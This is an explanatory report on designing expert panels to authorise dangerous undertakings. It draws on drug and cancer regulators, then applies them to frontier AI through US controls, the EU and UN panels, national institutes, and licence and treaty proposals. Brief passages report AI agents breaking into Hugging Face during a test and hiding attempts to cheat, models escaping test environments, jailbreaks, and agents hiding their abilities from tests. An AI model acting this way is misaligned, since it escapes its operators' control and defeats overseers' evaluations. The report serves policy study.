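Drug regulators and cancer researchers have decades of experience in recruiting experts and getting decisions from them. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has about 30 advisory committees, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, relies on committees whose members are mostly national nominees. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, assembles a new group of scientists for each volume of its reviews of what causes cancer. None of the three judges whether an undertaking might cause a global catastrophe, so they offer only an analogy for authorisation panels.

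The regulator has to list the disciplines it needs, call for candidates, check them for conflicts of interest, appoint members for fixed terms and give them access to confidential material. The members then take evidence, deliberate, vote, and publish their reasons and any dissents. The experiment that would alter a bat virus to infect human cells can serve as an example.

### Disciplines and candidates

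Under its review rules, IARC (2019) divides each group of experts into four subgroups, covering people's exposure to the suspected cause, cancer in humans, cancer in laboratory animals, and biological mechanisms. A regulator can draw up a similar list of specialties from the claims in the risk assessment. The case for the bat virus experiment might be that the virus will not escape, that it would spread poorly if it did, and that existing drugs would work against it. Checking those claims takes a specialist in laboratory containment, an epidemiologist and a pharmacologist as well as virologists.

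The main choice is between covering more fields and having more people in each. With only one expert per field, nobody else on the panel can check what each expert says. If the members keep deferring to one colleague on a claim the whole case depends on, the panel needs a second person from that field.

An open call for candidates can reach people officials have never heard of, but the busiest specialists may not answer it. IARC opens its call about a year before a meeting and closes it about four months later, but it finds most of its experts by searching the scientific literature. The FDA publishes requests for nominations, though the health secretary and the head of the agency can also appoint members directly.

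Member states appoint most members of the European committees. This gives governments a reason to accept the results and lets a country with few famous scientists put someone forward, but it also lets a government send someone who will protect its industry. The European Medicines Agency (2024) screens candidates' interests before formally accepting a nomination, which can reveal a shareholding but not an instruction from a ministry. If members' votes regularly match their governments' positions, the panel has become a negotiation between states. As a compromise, each state could nominate several people and an independent committee could choose among them.

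Nationality quotas can set a minimum, a maximum or both. Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), a campaign group's comments on draft rules for the EU's AI panel, supported at least one and at most three experts from each participating country, provided that qualified people applied. Without that proviso, a minimum can force a panel to appoint someone unqualified. A maximum can exclude people the panel needs. Suppose only 12 people can check a particular calculation, and seven are citizens of one country, three of a second and two of a third. A limit of one member per country would let the panel appoint only three of them, though it could still consult the others as witnesses without a vote.

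### Interests in a small field

In a narrow field, the most knowledgeable people often work for applicants or hope to apply themselves. Almost anyone able to judge the bat virus experiment will have worked with similar viruses, and many will have colleagues whose grants depend on such work continuing. Some will have no money at stake but will believe strongly in the research, which a disclosure form covering shares and consulting fees will not reveal. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, which advised the FDA on its committees, treats this "intellectual bias" as a separate problem from financial conflicts.

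Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that reviewers of grant applications at the US National Institutes of Health were better informed about the quality of projects in their own area, but also more biased. Their expertise helped at least as much as their bias hurt, so seeking impartial reviewers might have led to worse funding decisions. Bias is more dangerous on an authorisation panel, because a poor grant wastes money, whereas wrongly authorised work on a virus could start a pandemic.

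The FDA's drug committees provide the best evidence on financial interests, because members vote on specific questions, such as whether the agency should approve a drug. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared the votes of members who had financial ties with those of members who had none. It covered 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. The results are odds ratios, so the last column shows what they would mean if a member without ties had a 60 per cent chance of siding with the *sponsor*, the company whose drug was under review.

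| Member's financial ties | Odds of siding with the sponsor, relative to a member with no ties | Chance, if a member with no ties had a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (not statistically significant) | No clear difference |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 88% |

Someone who advises only the applicant is more likely to favour it. These figures do not prove that money changed anyone's mind, since a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its drugs. But for a regulator choosing members, the reason for the pattern matters less than the pattern itself.

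The result for members with ties to several companies is encouraging for drug regulation but may not apply to dangerous research. A drug company's competitors can gain if the FDA rejects its product. Laboratories that alter viruses compete too, but a lenient decision for one makes it easier for the others to get permission. A virologist with ties to all of them could therefore be as biased as one with ties to the applicant alone.

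Later work on the FDA found a less consistent pattern. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found that members with conflicts were slightly more likely to vote for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but less likely under a broader one. Members' expertise had a clearer effect on their votes. When a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, the average expertise on the committees dropped sharply, and members voted for approval more often. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and also found mixed evidence on whether conflicts affected members' votes.

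### Exclusion, disclosure and witnesses

The European rules, in force since May 2025, rely mainly on excluding people with ties to industry. Generally, nobody may take part in the agency's work while employed by a drug company, advising one on general matters or holding shares in one. Some restrictions on former employees and consultants last three years. A member who plans to take a job in the industry must immediately tell the agency, which then removes them from all further work.

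The FDA also excludes members with financial conflicts, but it can grant a waiver if it needs their expertise or considers the interest too small to matter. For 17 meetings of its opioid committees between June 2018 and May 2025, it issued 496 invitations to members. These led to 15 recusals and one waiver, for a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms. Seven times, the agency also let members take part despite an appearance of bias. It publishes its waivers in advance, so outsiders can object. But GAO found that in 2019 the FDA had withdrawn its guidance on how it identifies financial conflicts, and still had not replaced it.

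A third option is to hear from conflicted experts without giving them a vote. In Europe, an "expert witness" can give evidence and answer the company's questions, but cannot join the committee's discussions. IARC's equivalent, the invited specialist, can join the discussions but cannot help classify the substance or draft the sections that interpret cancer data. IARC's members can therefore question the specialist as doubts arise, but the specialist also has more chance to influence them.

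An authorisation panel could sensibly exclude anyone with a current tie to the applicant, hear the specialists it needs as witnesses, and publish every member's interests before the first meeting. IARC publishes members' interests about two months ahead, partly so that outsiders can report anything a member has left out. A panel has excluded too many people if no remaining member can follow the calculation without the witness's help, because the witness is then effectively deciding the case. If members declare serious interests and nobody ever stands down, disclosure has failed.

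Lay members can have conflicts too. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 FDA committee meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 per cent of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group funded by drug companies. At 11 per cent, the group's donors included the sponsor of the product under review. Representatives often did not disclose these ties at the meeting, and the FDA's disclosure form covers them in a short section headed "Other Involvements". The study did not test whether the ties affected votes. A panel on virus research could face the same problem if it recruited lay members from charities that fund vaccine development.

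### Terms, secrets and evidence

FDA committee members serve for up to four years. Members of the European committees serve for three, and their governments can usually renew the appointment. Renewal keeps experienced people but gives them a reason to please whoever appoints them. A single six-year term would remove that incentive. On a panel of nine, the regulator could replace three members every two years, so that most of the panel would always have some experience. If governments can renew terms, it is a warning sign when they rarely reappoint members who vote against them.

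The regulator could instead choose new members for each case, as IARC does for each volume. This matches the experts to the subject, but it lets officials pick people whose answer they can predict. The FDA combines the two methods by adding temporary members to a standing committee for particular meetings. An authorisation panel could do the same, as long as someone other than the officials handling the application chose the temporary members.

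Members also need to see confidential material. IARC mostly avoids this problem by relying on published studies, but the risk assessment for a new virus may contain details that nobody should publish. The Future of Life Institute wanted the EU's panel to give access only to the member drafting an opinion and those assigned to help, and to end it 30 days after the task unless they justified an extension. That would limit leaks, but the other members would be voting on evidence they had not seen. For an authorisation decision, at least two members from different fields should read everything, and every voting member should see the full safety argument with only the production instructions removed. The applicant should not decide what counts as production instructions.

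The panel has to decide whom to invite to give evidence and whom to let speak. Open hearings can attract mainly supporters. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* covers 161 FDA committee meetings from 2015 to 2023, at which some 43 per cent of public speakers reported a conflict of interest and most speakers supported approval. In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, the odds of favourable testimony were 3 to 6 times as high for speakers with financial conflicts as for others. Drug companies sometimes pay for speakers' travel. The people a future pandemic would harm have no comparable sponsor, so the regulator should pay critics to prepare a case, perhaps through an opposing expert team. If most of the witnesses are the applicant's colleagues, the regulator has not done this.

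### Discussion and shared mistakes

IARC's experts meet for about eight days. Subgroups revise their drafts, and then the whole group reviews them. Someone who did not take part in a study leads the discussion of it, so that authors do not assess their own work. An authorisation panel could also ask members to write down their judgements before they hear anyone else's. The record would show whether members later changed their minds because of a new argument or simply moved towards the chair's opinion.

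Voting can correct individual mistakes. If nine members each have a 70 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority has a 90 per cent chance of being right. With 25 such members, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. This is an example of the *jury theorem*, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

But members' errors are rarely independent. If one flawed argument can mislead them all, the calculation becomes:

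C = (1 − f) × M

- C is the overall chance that the majority is right.
- f is the chance that a shared flaw misleads every member.
- M is the chance that the majority is right when there is no shared flaw.

If f is 10 per cent, a panel of nine is right 0.9 × 0.9 of the time, or about 81 per cent. A panel of 25 is right 88 per cent of the time, and no panel, however large, can exceed 90 per cent. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two main assumptions, that voters are competent and that they are independent, are in fundamental tension. For example, reading the same good research makes experts more competent but also exposes them to the same mistakes.

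Replacing four British virologists with four from other countries does not remove a shared flaw if they all learned the same methods from the same papers. Someone from another discipline might notice it. If an epidemiologist spotted the flaw four times out of five and convinced the others, f would fall from 10 to 2 per cent. The panel of nine would then be right about 88 per cent of the time, as often as the panel of 25 with no epidemiologist. The gap in the collider safety argument came to light in a similar way, when a physicist and a philosopher worked on it together. Foreign members can still help when a shared error comes from national interests or loyalty to one institution.

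Mixing disciplines helps only if the members talk to one another, so that one field can expose another's mistake before the vote. Suppose the panel has three members from each of three fields, and each field relies on a different argument with its own 10 per cent chance of misleading all three of that field's members. If they vote without discussion, the majority is right only about 76 per cent of the time, which is worse than when everyone relied on the same argument. Exactly one group is misled about 24 per cent of the time, and the majority is then right only if at least five of the other six members are right.

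The same arithmetic helps with the choice between experts and outsiders. Suppose that excluding everyone with a stake in the research replaces members who are right 70 per cent of the time with members who are right 60 per cent of the time. The majority would then be right 73 per cent of the time instead of 90. Exclusion would still be worthwhile if a shared interest would otherwise mislead all the specialists in more than about 19 per cent of cases. Nobody has measured that figure for dangerous research, but a regulator can at least ask whether it's likely to be that high.

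### How many votes to require

The table shows the results when nine independent members, each right 70 per cent of the time as before, vote on whether a risk assessment is sound. Unanimity and a single-member veto treat doubt differently, because an abstention defeats a unanimous vote but does not count as a veto. For the veto, the example assumes that each member abstains 20 per cent of the time and objects to 10 per cent of sound assessments and 50 per cent of unsound ones.

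| Rule for approval | Unsound assessment passes | Sound assessment fails |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (5 of 9) | 10% | 10% |
| Supermajority (7 of 9) | 0.4% | 54% |
| Unanimity (9 of 9) | 0.002% | 96% |
| Approval unless one member vetoes it | 0.2% | 61% |

If sound and unsound assessments are equally common, requiring seven votes instead of five makes sense when a wrongful approval does at least five times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Requiring nine instead of seven makes sense only when a wrongful approval does about 100 times as much harm, which it might well do if the undertaking involves a virus that could cause a pandemic.

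However, stricter voting rules do not protect against mistakes that all members share. Suppose 10 per cent of unsound assessments contain an error that no member can see. A panel deciding by simple majority would then approve about 19 per cent of them, one requiring seven votes about 10.4 per cent, and one requiring unanimity still 10 per cent. A regulator that already requires seven votes would prevent more bad approvals by paying for an independent check of the argument than by requiring unanimity.

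A panel can also use different voting rules for different decisions. The Future of Life Institute argued that a simple majority should be enough for the EU's panel to issue an alert about an AI model, because an alert does not automatically lead to regulation. An authorisation panel of nine might let any three members demand another calculation but require seven votes for approval. Warning signs include a series of 5–4 approvals in the top tier under a majority rule, or a member using a veto to block projects repeatedly without identifying a flaw.

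IARC aims for consensus, which it defines as broad but not necessarily unanimous agreement. The chair may poll members when agreement is unclear. Seeking consensus encourages members to keep discussing a disagreement, but it can also produce wording so vague that everyone can accept it. A regulator deciding whether to authorise an undertaking needs a clear answer, so a recorded vote should follow the discussion.

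### Reasons and dissents

The regulator should decide the exact wording of the question before the panel hears evidence, and publish the question with the answer. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA's wording varied substantially even between votes on the same kind of decision, which may have influenced the votes. The FDA usually followed its advisers. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side favouring approval. In most cases where it approved a drug after a negative vote, it did not consult the committee again.

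IARC publishes a summary two to four weeks after a meeting and the full volume after about nine months. It keeps the drafts private because they could mislead readers about what the group finally agreed. The volume is the joint work of the whole group, with no individually written sections. That suits a scientific review, but a regulator considering a dangerous undertaking needs to know what the minority thought. If two members voted against the bat virus experiment because the containment estimate assumed that staff never make mistakes, another expert could test that objection, but only if the panel published it along with the 7–2 result.

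Members may be reluctant to dissent publicly in a field where they depend on colleagues for jobs and grants. The panel could publish dissents anonymously and give the regulator the names in confidence, though in a very small field colleagues might still guess who wrote them. If members raise serious doubts in their written judgements but no dissent ever appears, the regulator should ask them privately why they dropped their objections.

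## Panels for frontier AI and who could sit on them now

In early December 2026, no government appeared to require an expert panel to review a frontier AI model before a company trained or released it. But officials had begun to decide which models people could use. The US government forced two models off the market in June 2026, then controlled early access to a third. China's government has a veto over the AI products its citizens can use, according to an opinion piece from the James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank.

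Several groups of experts could help with decisions about authorising frontier AI. The European Union has a panel of 60 people who can warn its regulator about a dangerous model. The United Nations has a panel of 40 that writes reports, and some governments have institutes that test models.

### American controls without a panel

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The review can take up to 30 days and focuses on hacking and other threats to national security, according to HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a requirement unless an existing statute or a new law from Congress authorised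 it.

Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power, applying export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models from the American developer Anthropic. It told the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could comply only by disabling the models for everyone. Officials seem to have worried that a *jailbreak*, a way round a model's safeguards, would let people use Fable's hacking abilities. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models may need government oversight, but objected that this decision was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold.

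OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The administration reportedly cleared a broad launch in July.

A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the government now does approve releases. The wording of the order supports the White House, but what happened to Anthropic gives other developers a strong reason to treat a request as a command. The law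 did not require officials to consult independent experts or publish reasons in either case.

The government completed the detailed framework for its reviews in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) found that the framework was still secret in mid-October, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether developers could share those models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

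On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump then put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). All three are political officials rather than scientists.

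The companies met administration officials on 3 December and agreed on some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. The auditors will depend on the companies for their fees, as the World Bank's dam experts depend on borrowers, but no lender like the Bank can back the auditors by withholding money from the companies.

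The accord could still affect companies that did not sign it. Voluntary commitments can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter. A developer without an outside auditor might then find it harder to defend itself after an accident.

Illinois's audit law, California's AB 1405 on AI auditors, and the pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI to admit embedded evaluators (outsiders who work inside the company) also rely on outside scrutiny without requiring a panel's permission. State rules can have effects well beyond the state. El Cronista's *UN* reported on a September event where a Californian senator defended another measure, SB 813. Speakers there argued that companies will follow the strictest standard because training a frontier model costs too much to make a separate version for each jurisdiction.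 That argument applies to rules about how a company builds a model, but a company can more easily keep a finished model out of one state.

### The European Union's panel

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs, to train the model. The developer must notify the European Commission but does not need its permission to train or release the model.

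The Commission gained new regulatory powers in August 2026, as The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* notes. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, evaluate a model, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. These powers apply mostly after a developer has built the model, so the Commission can keep a dangerous model from European customers but cannot guarantee that nobody trains one.

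The scientific panel advises the AI Office. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the European Commission appoints up to 60 experts after an open call, for renewable two-year terms. The panel must include one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified people apply and that the panel still covers the necessary fields. The second condition, which was not in the wording that the Future of Life Institute had supported, lets the Commission depart from the quota when following it would leave the panel without, say, a specialist in AI-assisted hacking.

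At least four-fifths of the members must come from those 30 countries, which leaves up to 12 places on a panel of 60 for people from elsewhere. The rules reserve no seats for them, so a future Commission could appoint none. The first 60 members, appointed in June 2026, include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. Corriere Comunicazioni's *AI Act, enforcement affidato agli esperti* gives the full list.

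The panel's strongest tool is a *qualified alert*, a reasoned warning that a model may pose a risk at European level. It needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to open an investigation, take other measures or close the case. The Future of Life Institute wanted the office to publish a summary of each decision, but the adopted rules don't require this, so an official can reject the experts' warning without explaining why in public.

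Members can also ask to see a company's confidential documents. One member, the *rapporteur*, leads each task with up to two contributors. If at least a third of the panel agrees, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to request the documents. The office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and contributors see what the company sends, so at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert must come from members who have not seen that evidence.

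After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had escaped its test environment, whether this had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. On 23 November the members met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of their work on hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no qualified alert, so the panel seems not to have used its main power yet.

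### The United Nations panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is fully international because the General Assembly appoints its members. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and the secretary-general recommended 40. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years, according to the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the UN describes them as geographically diverse and balanced between men and women.

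The panel writes an annual report that brings together existing research, as Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026) explains. It does not license models, and developers do not have to wait for its opinion. But it can work faster than an annual report suggests. It first met in March and published preliminary findings in July. In September it issued a brief on an attack by OpenAI's *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. During a test, the agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

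dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some had hidden their attempts to cheat. The UN panel concluded that the incident gave no assurance that people can reliably control such agents. An authorisation panel could use this analysis to examine the next application, but the UN's experts could only publish it after the attack.

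On the day of the brief, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. The secretary-general also pointed to a call for governments to explore a new international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when models crossed capability thresholds. Even this institution might only bring governments together to talk.

Balance and independence will be hard to maintain. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argues that such a panel needs political legitimacy if governments are to use its work, and freedom from political influence if anyone is to believe it. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported close ties between the UN panel and donors who had financed AI companies it had assessed. Such ties don't prove bias, but they would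 matter much more if the panel could block a company's product.

Bengio co-chairs the UN panel as well as sitting on the European one, so the two panels' opinions would not be fully independent.

### The national institutes

Government AI institutes have the most practical experience of testing unreleased models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports that by early 2025 Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada had set up such institutes or similar offices. China had no official national institute, but five Chinese organisations together did similar work. The British and American institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

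Nine countries and the EU formed an international network of these bodies in November 2024 to share methods. The network cannot license or stop a model. Its members also differ in what they can examine, since an institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. Institutes can use each other's results only if they have common methods and trust each other's work enough to accept it.

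| | EU scientific panel | UN scientific panel | National institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | European Commission | UN General Assembly | Each government |
| Main work | Advises the regulator and issues alerts | Publishes assessments of AI | Test models |
| Access to company secrets | A few members, through the AI Office | No power to demand them | Often by agreement with the company |
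| Power over a model | None, but the Commission can act on an alert | None | Usually none of their own |

### Licences from a national regulator

Two campaign groups have published plans that would give experts a role before training begins. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning each national institute into an independent regulator that issues three kinds of licence:

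- A *training licence* covers any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The applicant must describe how it will reduce the risks and shut the system down if they become unacceptable.
- A *compute licence* covers data centres that can perform more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. They must track their hardware and check who their customers are.
- An *application licence* covers products built on a licensed model. Approval is automatic if the product does not significantly increase the model's abilities.

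The second threshold is much stricter than the first. A data centre running at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second would need 100 million seconds, or just over three years, to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The compute licence would therefore cover many centres that could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. This makes it harder for a developer to combine several small centres without anyone noticing, but gives the regulator many more licences to administer.

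An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. A separate Scientific Advisory Group would advise it on new capabilities, risks and safety measures. The plan does not specify who would appoint the group's scientists, or whether the board would have to consult the group about each application. A legislature that adopted the plan would need to settle both points, or the board could avoid consulting the group about a difficult case.

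The regulator would also ban certain capabilities, such as surpassing human intelligence in general tasks or improving other AI systems, however much computing power the developer used. The group would have to advise on whether a model had a banned capability, which is partly a scientific question and partly a matter of definition.

### A treaty with the power to pause

Scholefield and her co-authors, two of them at the Existential Risk Observatory, propose a treaty that would give the institutes power over AI development. The institutes would set and revise a computing threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model above the threshold at several points during training, with access to its inner workings. They could also demand a *safety case*, a structured argument that the risks stay below a set level. Accredited private auditors could examine the company's security and management.

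If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the states in the treaty would have to ensure that its development stopped. Governments would keep control of the inspectors and courts, while the institutes decided when to use them. The treaty would work only if the United States and China joined. The proposal does not give the network a voting rule, so it is unclear what would happen if the British institute wanted a pause and the American one did not.

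Setting the threshold would also be contentious. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements that start regulating at 10<sup>21</sup>, 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The highest figure is 10,000 times the lowest. Improved methods let developers train equally capable models with less computing power, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. Some researchers propose reviewing it every couple of months.

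The hardest problem is deciding what counts as proof that a model is dangerous or safe. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. For example, it may answer biology questions correctly but be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as other dangerous industries must, though they concede that nobody can yet fully explain how these models reach their conclusions.

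The treaty follows the second approach, because the institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable. But Britain's institute has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes demanded near-certainty, they would have to stop almost every model above the threshold. Under a more lenient standard, they would approve models on evidence that the testers consider incomplete.

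### Secrecy, speed and political control

Developers do not want rivals to learn their training methods or obtain a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. One answer is to divide the review by how sensitive the information is, with private auditors running tests that need only an ordinary user's access and public officials with security clearance examining the weights.

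Governments also restrict access to information and models. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the threshold for the American reviews is classified, and the government sees a model before any other outside partner. The June export order would have barred a foreign panel member from using Fable 5, even inside the United States. A panel with foreign members would need a specific exemption from such orders, or some of its experts could lose access during a case.

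One objection from the companies is delay. OpenAI's finance director, Sarah Friar, has called for a "balance" so that safety rules do not slow innovation too much. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported that the UN panel also sees a danger in waiting for clear evidence of a risk, because by then it may be too late to act. Short deadlines help with the first concern, but the second supports a rule that a project cannot begin merely because the authorising panel has run out of time.

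Panels also depend on company staff for information. Some developers say they can test their own models better than outsiders because they know how to get the best performance from them. That may be true, but relying on a company's own tests gives it considerable influence over what the panel finds. The panel could let company engineers help with a test while its own experts chose the questions and kept the full results.

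Former employees can provide some of the same knowledge. During their term, the EU's experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The EU does not expressly bar people who recently left a company or still own its shares, though they must declare any interest that might compromise them. The European drug regulator's stricter rules on shareholdings would suit an authorisation panel better, since a refusal could reduce a company's value by billions of dollars.

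People with very different politics fear that a government could abuse the power to approve models. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could extract concessions from companies or restrict speech. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party early access to a model before an election. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. Rozenshtein, a law professor, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the government should be able to block a model if third-party assessment shows unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism. An independent panel that published its opinions could provide some of that protection.

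The current US administration is unlikely to accept an international panel's veto. Trump told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI, and the United States had insisted on a recorded vote when the Assembly appointed its panel. A treaty without the United States would not cover the country whose developers produce most of the world's notable models.

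### One application before three panels

A hypothetical American company applies to train a model in Texas with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The law requires authorisation above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Every number in this example, including those in the table, is an assumption.

In its risk assessment, the company claims that nobody can steal the weights, that tests during training will reveal any dangerous hacking ability, and that it will stop training if they do. The panel has to decide whether the assessment is reliable. Because the model does not exist yet, the panel examines the company's plan and previous model. Training takes 100 days, and the panel checks new test results when it is one-third and two-thirds complete.

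| | National panel | International panel | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it | US regulator appoints nine Americans | Treaty states appoint 15 people through their institutes | US regulator appoints six Americans and three people nominated by other governments |
| Who sees the evidence | All nine, after security clearance | Three testers see the model; all 15 see the safety case | All nine see the safety case; two Americans and one foreigner examine the model at a secure site |
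| First review | 45 days | 120 days | 60 days |
| Each check during training | 5 days | 120 days if the full panel meets | 5 days |
| Effect of a refusal | Stops the project in the United States | Stops it in every treaty state, if they enforce the ruling | Stops it in the United States and warns other governments |

The national panel could recruit from universities, government laboratories and the American institute, along with former company researchers who had sold their shares. It would be the easiest to set up, since Congress could create it without foreign agreement. The first review need not cost much if the company applies while its computers are still training another model. The later checks would leave the computers idle, and at $4 million a day, two five-day checks would cost $40 million.

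If the panel refused, the regulator could go to court and inspect the data centre. The company might then try to train the model abroad, unless the law also covered American companies' foreign projects and exports of the necessary chips. A refusal would not bind a Chinese developer with a similar plan. The unilateralist's curse would apply too, because several countries could each approve such models separately.

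The international panel could draw on the institutes' staff and the UN panel's members. Its slow start might be tolerable, but two further reviews of 120 days each would leave the machines idle for 240 days and cost $960 million. The panel would therefore have to let a small team, perhaps led by the American institute, carry out the checks during training. The other countries' experts could inspect the team's methods beforehand and see its results, much as nuclear regulators review one another.

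The panel's refusal would achieve the most if both the United States and China had joined the treaty, because the company could not move the project to another member and its main foreign rivals would face the same rule. If the United States stayed out, the panel could not stop the work in Texas. Treaty members could only keep the finished model out of their own markets, which would reduce the company's income but not prevent someone from stealing the weights or the model from escaping during a test.

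For the mixed panel, other governments could nominate a tester from the British institute, a member of the EU panel and a specialist from Japan or Singapore. The US regulator would need to exempt them from export controls and let them examine the model on site. If approval required seven votes, the three foreign members could block it by voting together. They could not reveal company secrets to their governments, but they could publish a dissent explaining, for example, why the tests would miss an agent that hid its abilities.

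The mixed panel's refusal would have the same legal force in the United States as the national panel's. Other governments would have more reason to trust it, because experts they had nominated would have heard the evidence. Those governments could agree in advance to refuse the same project if the company brought it to them. China could still approve its own version unless it accepted a similar arrangement.
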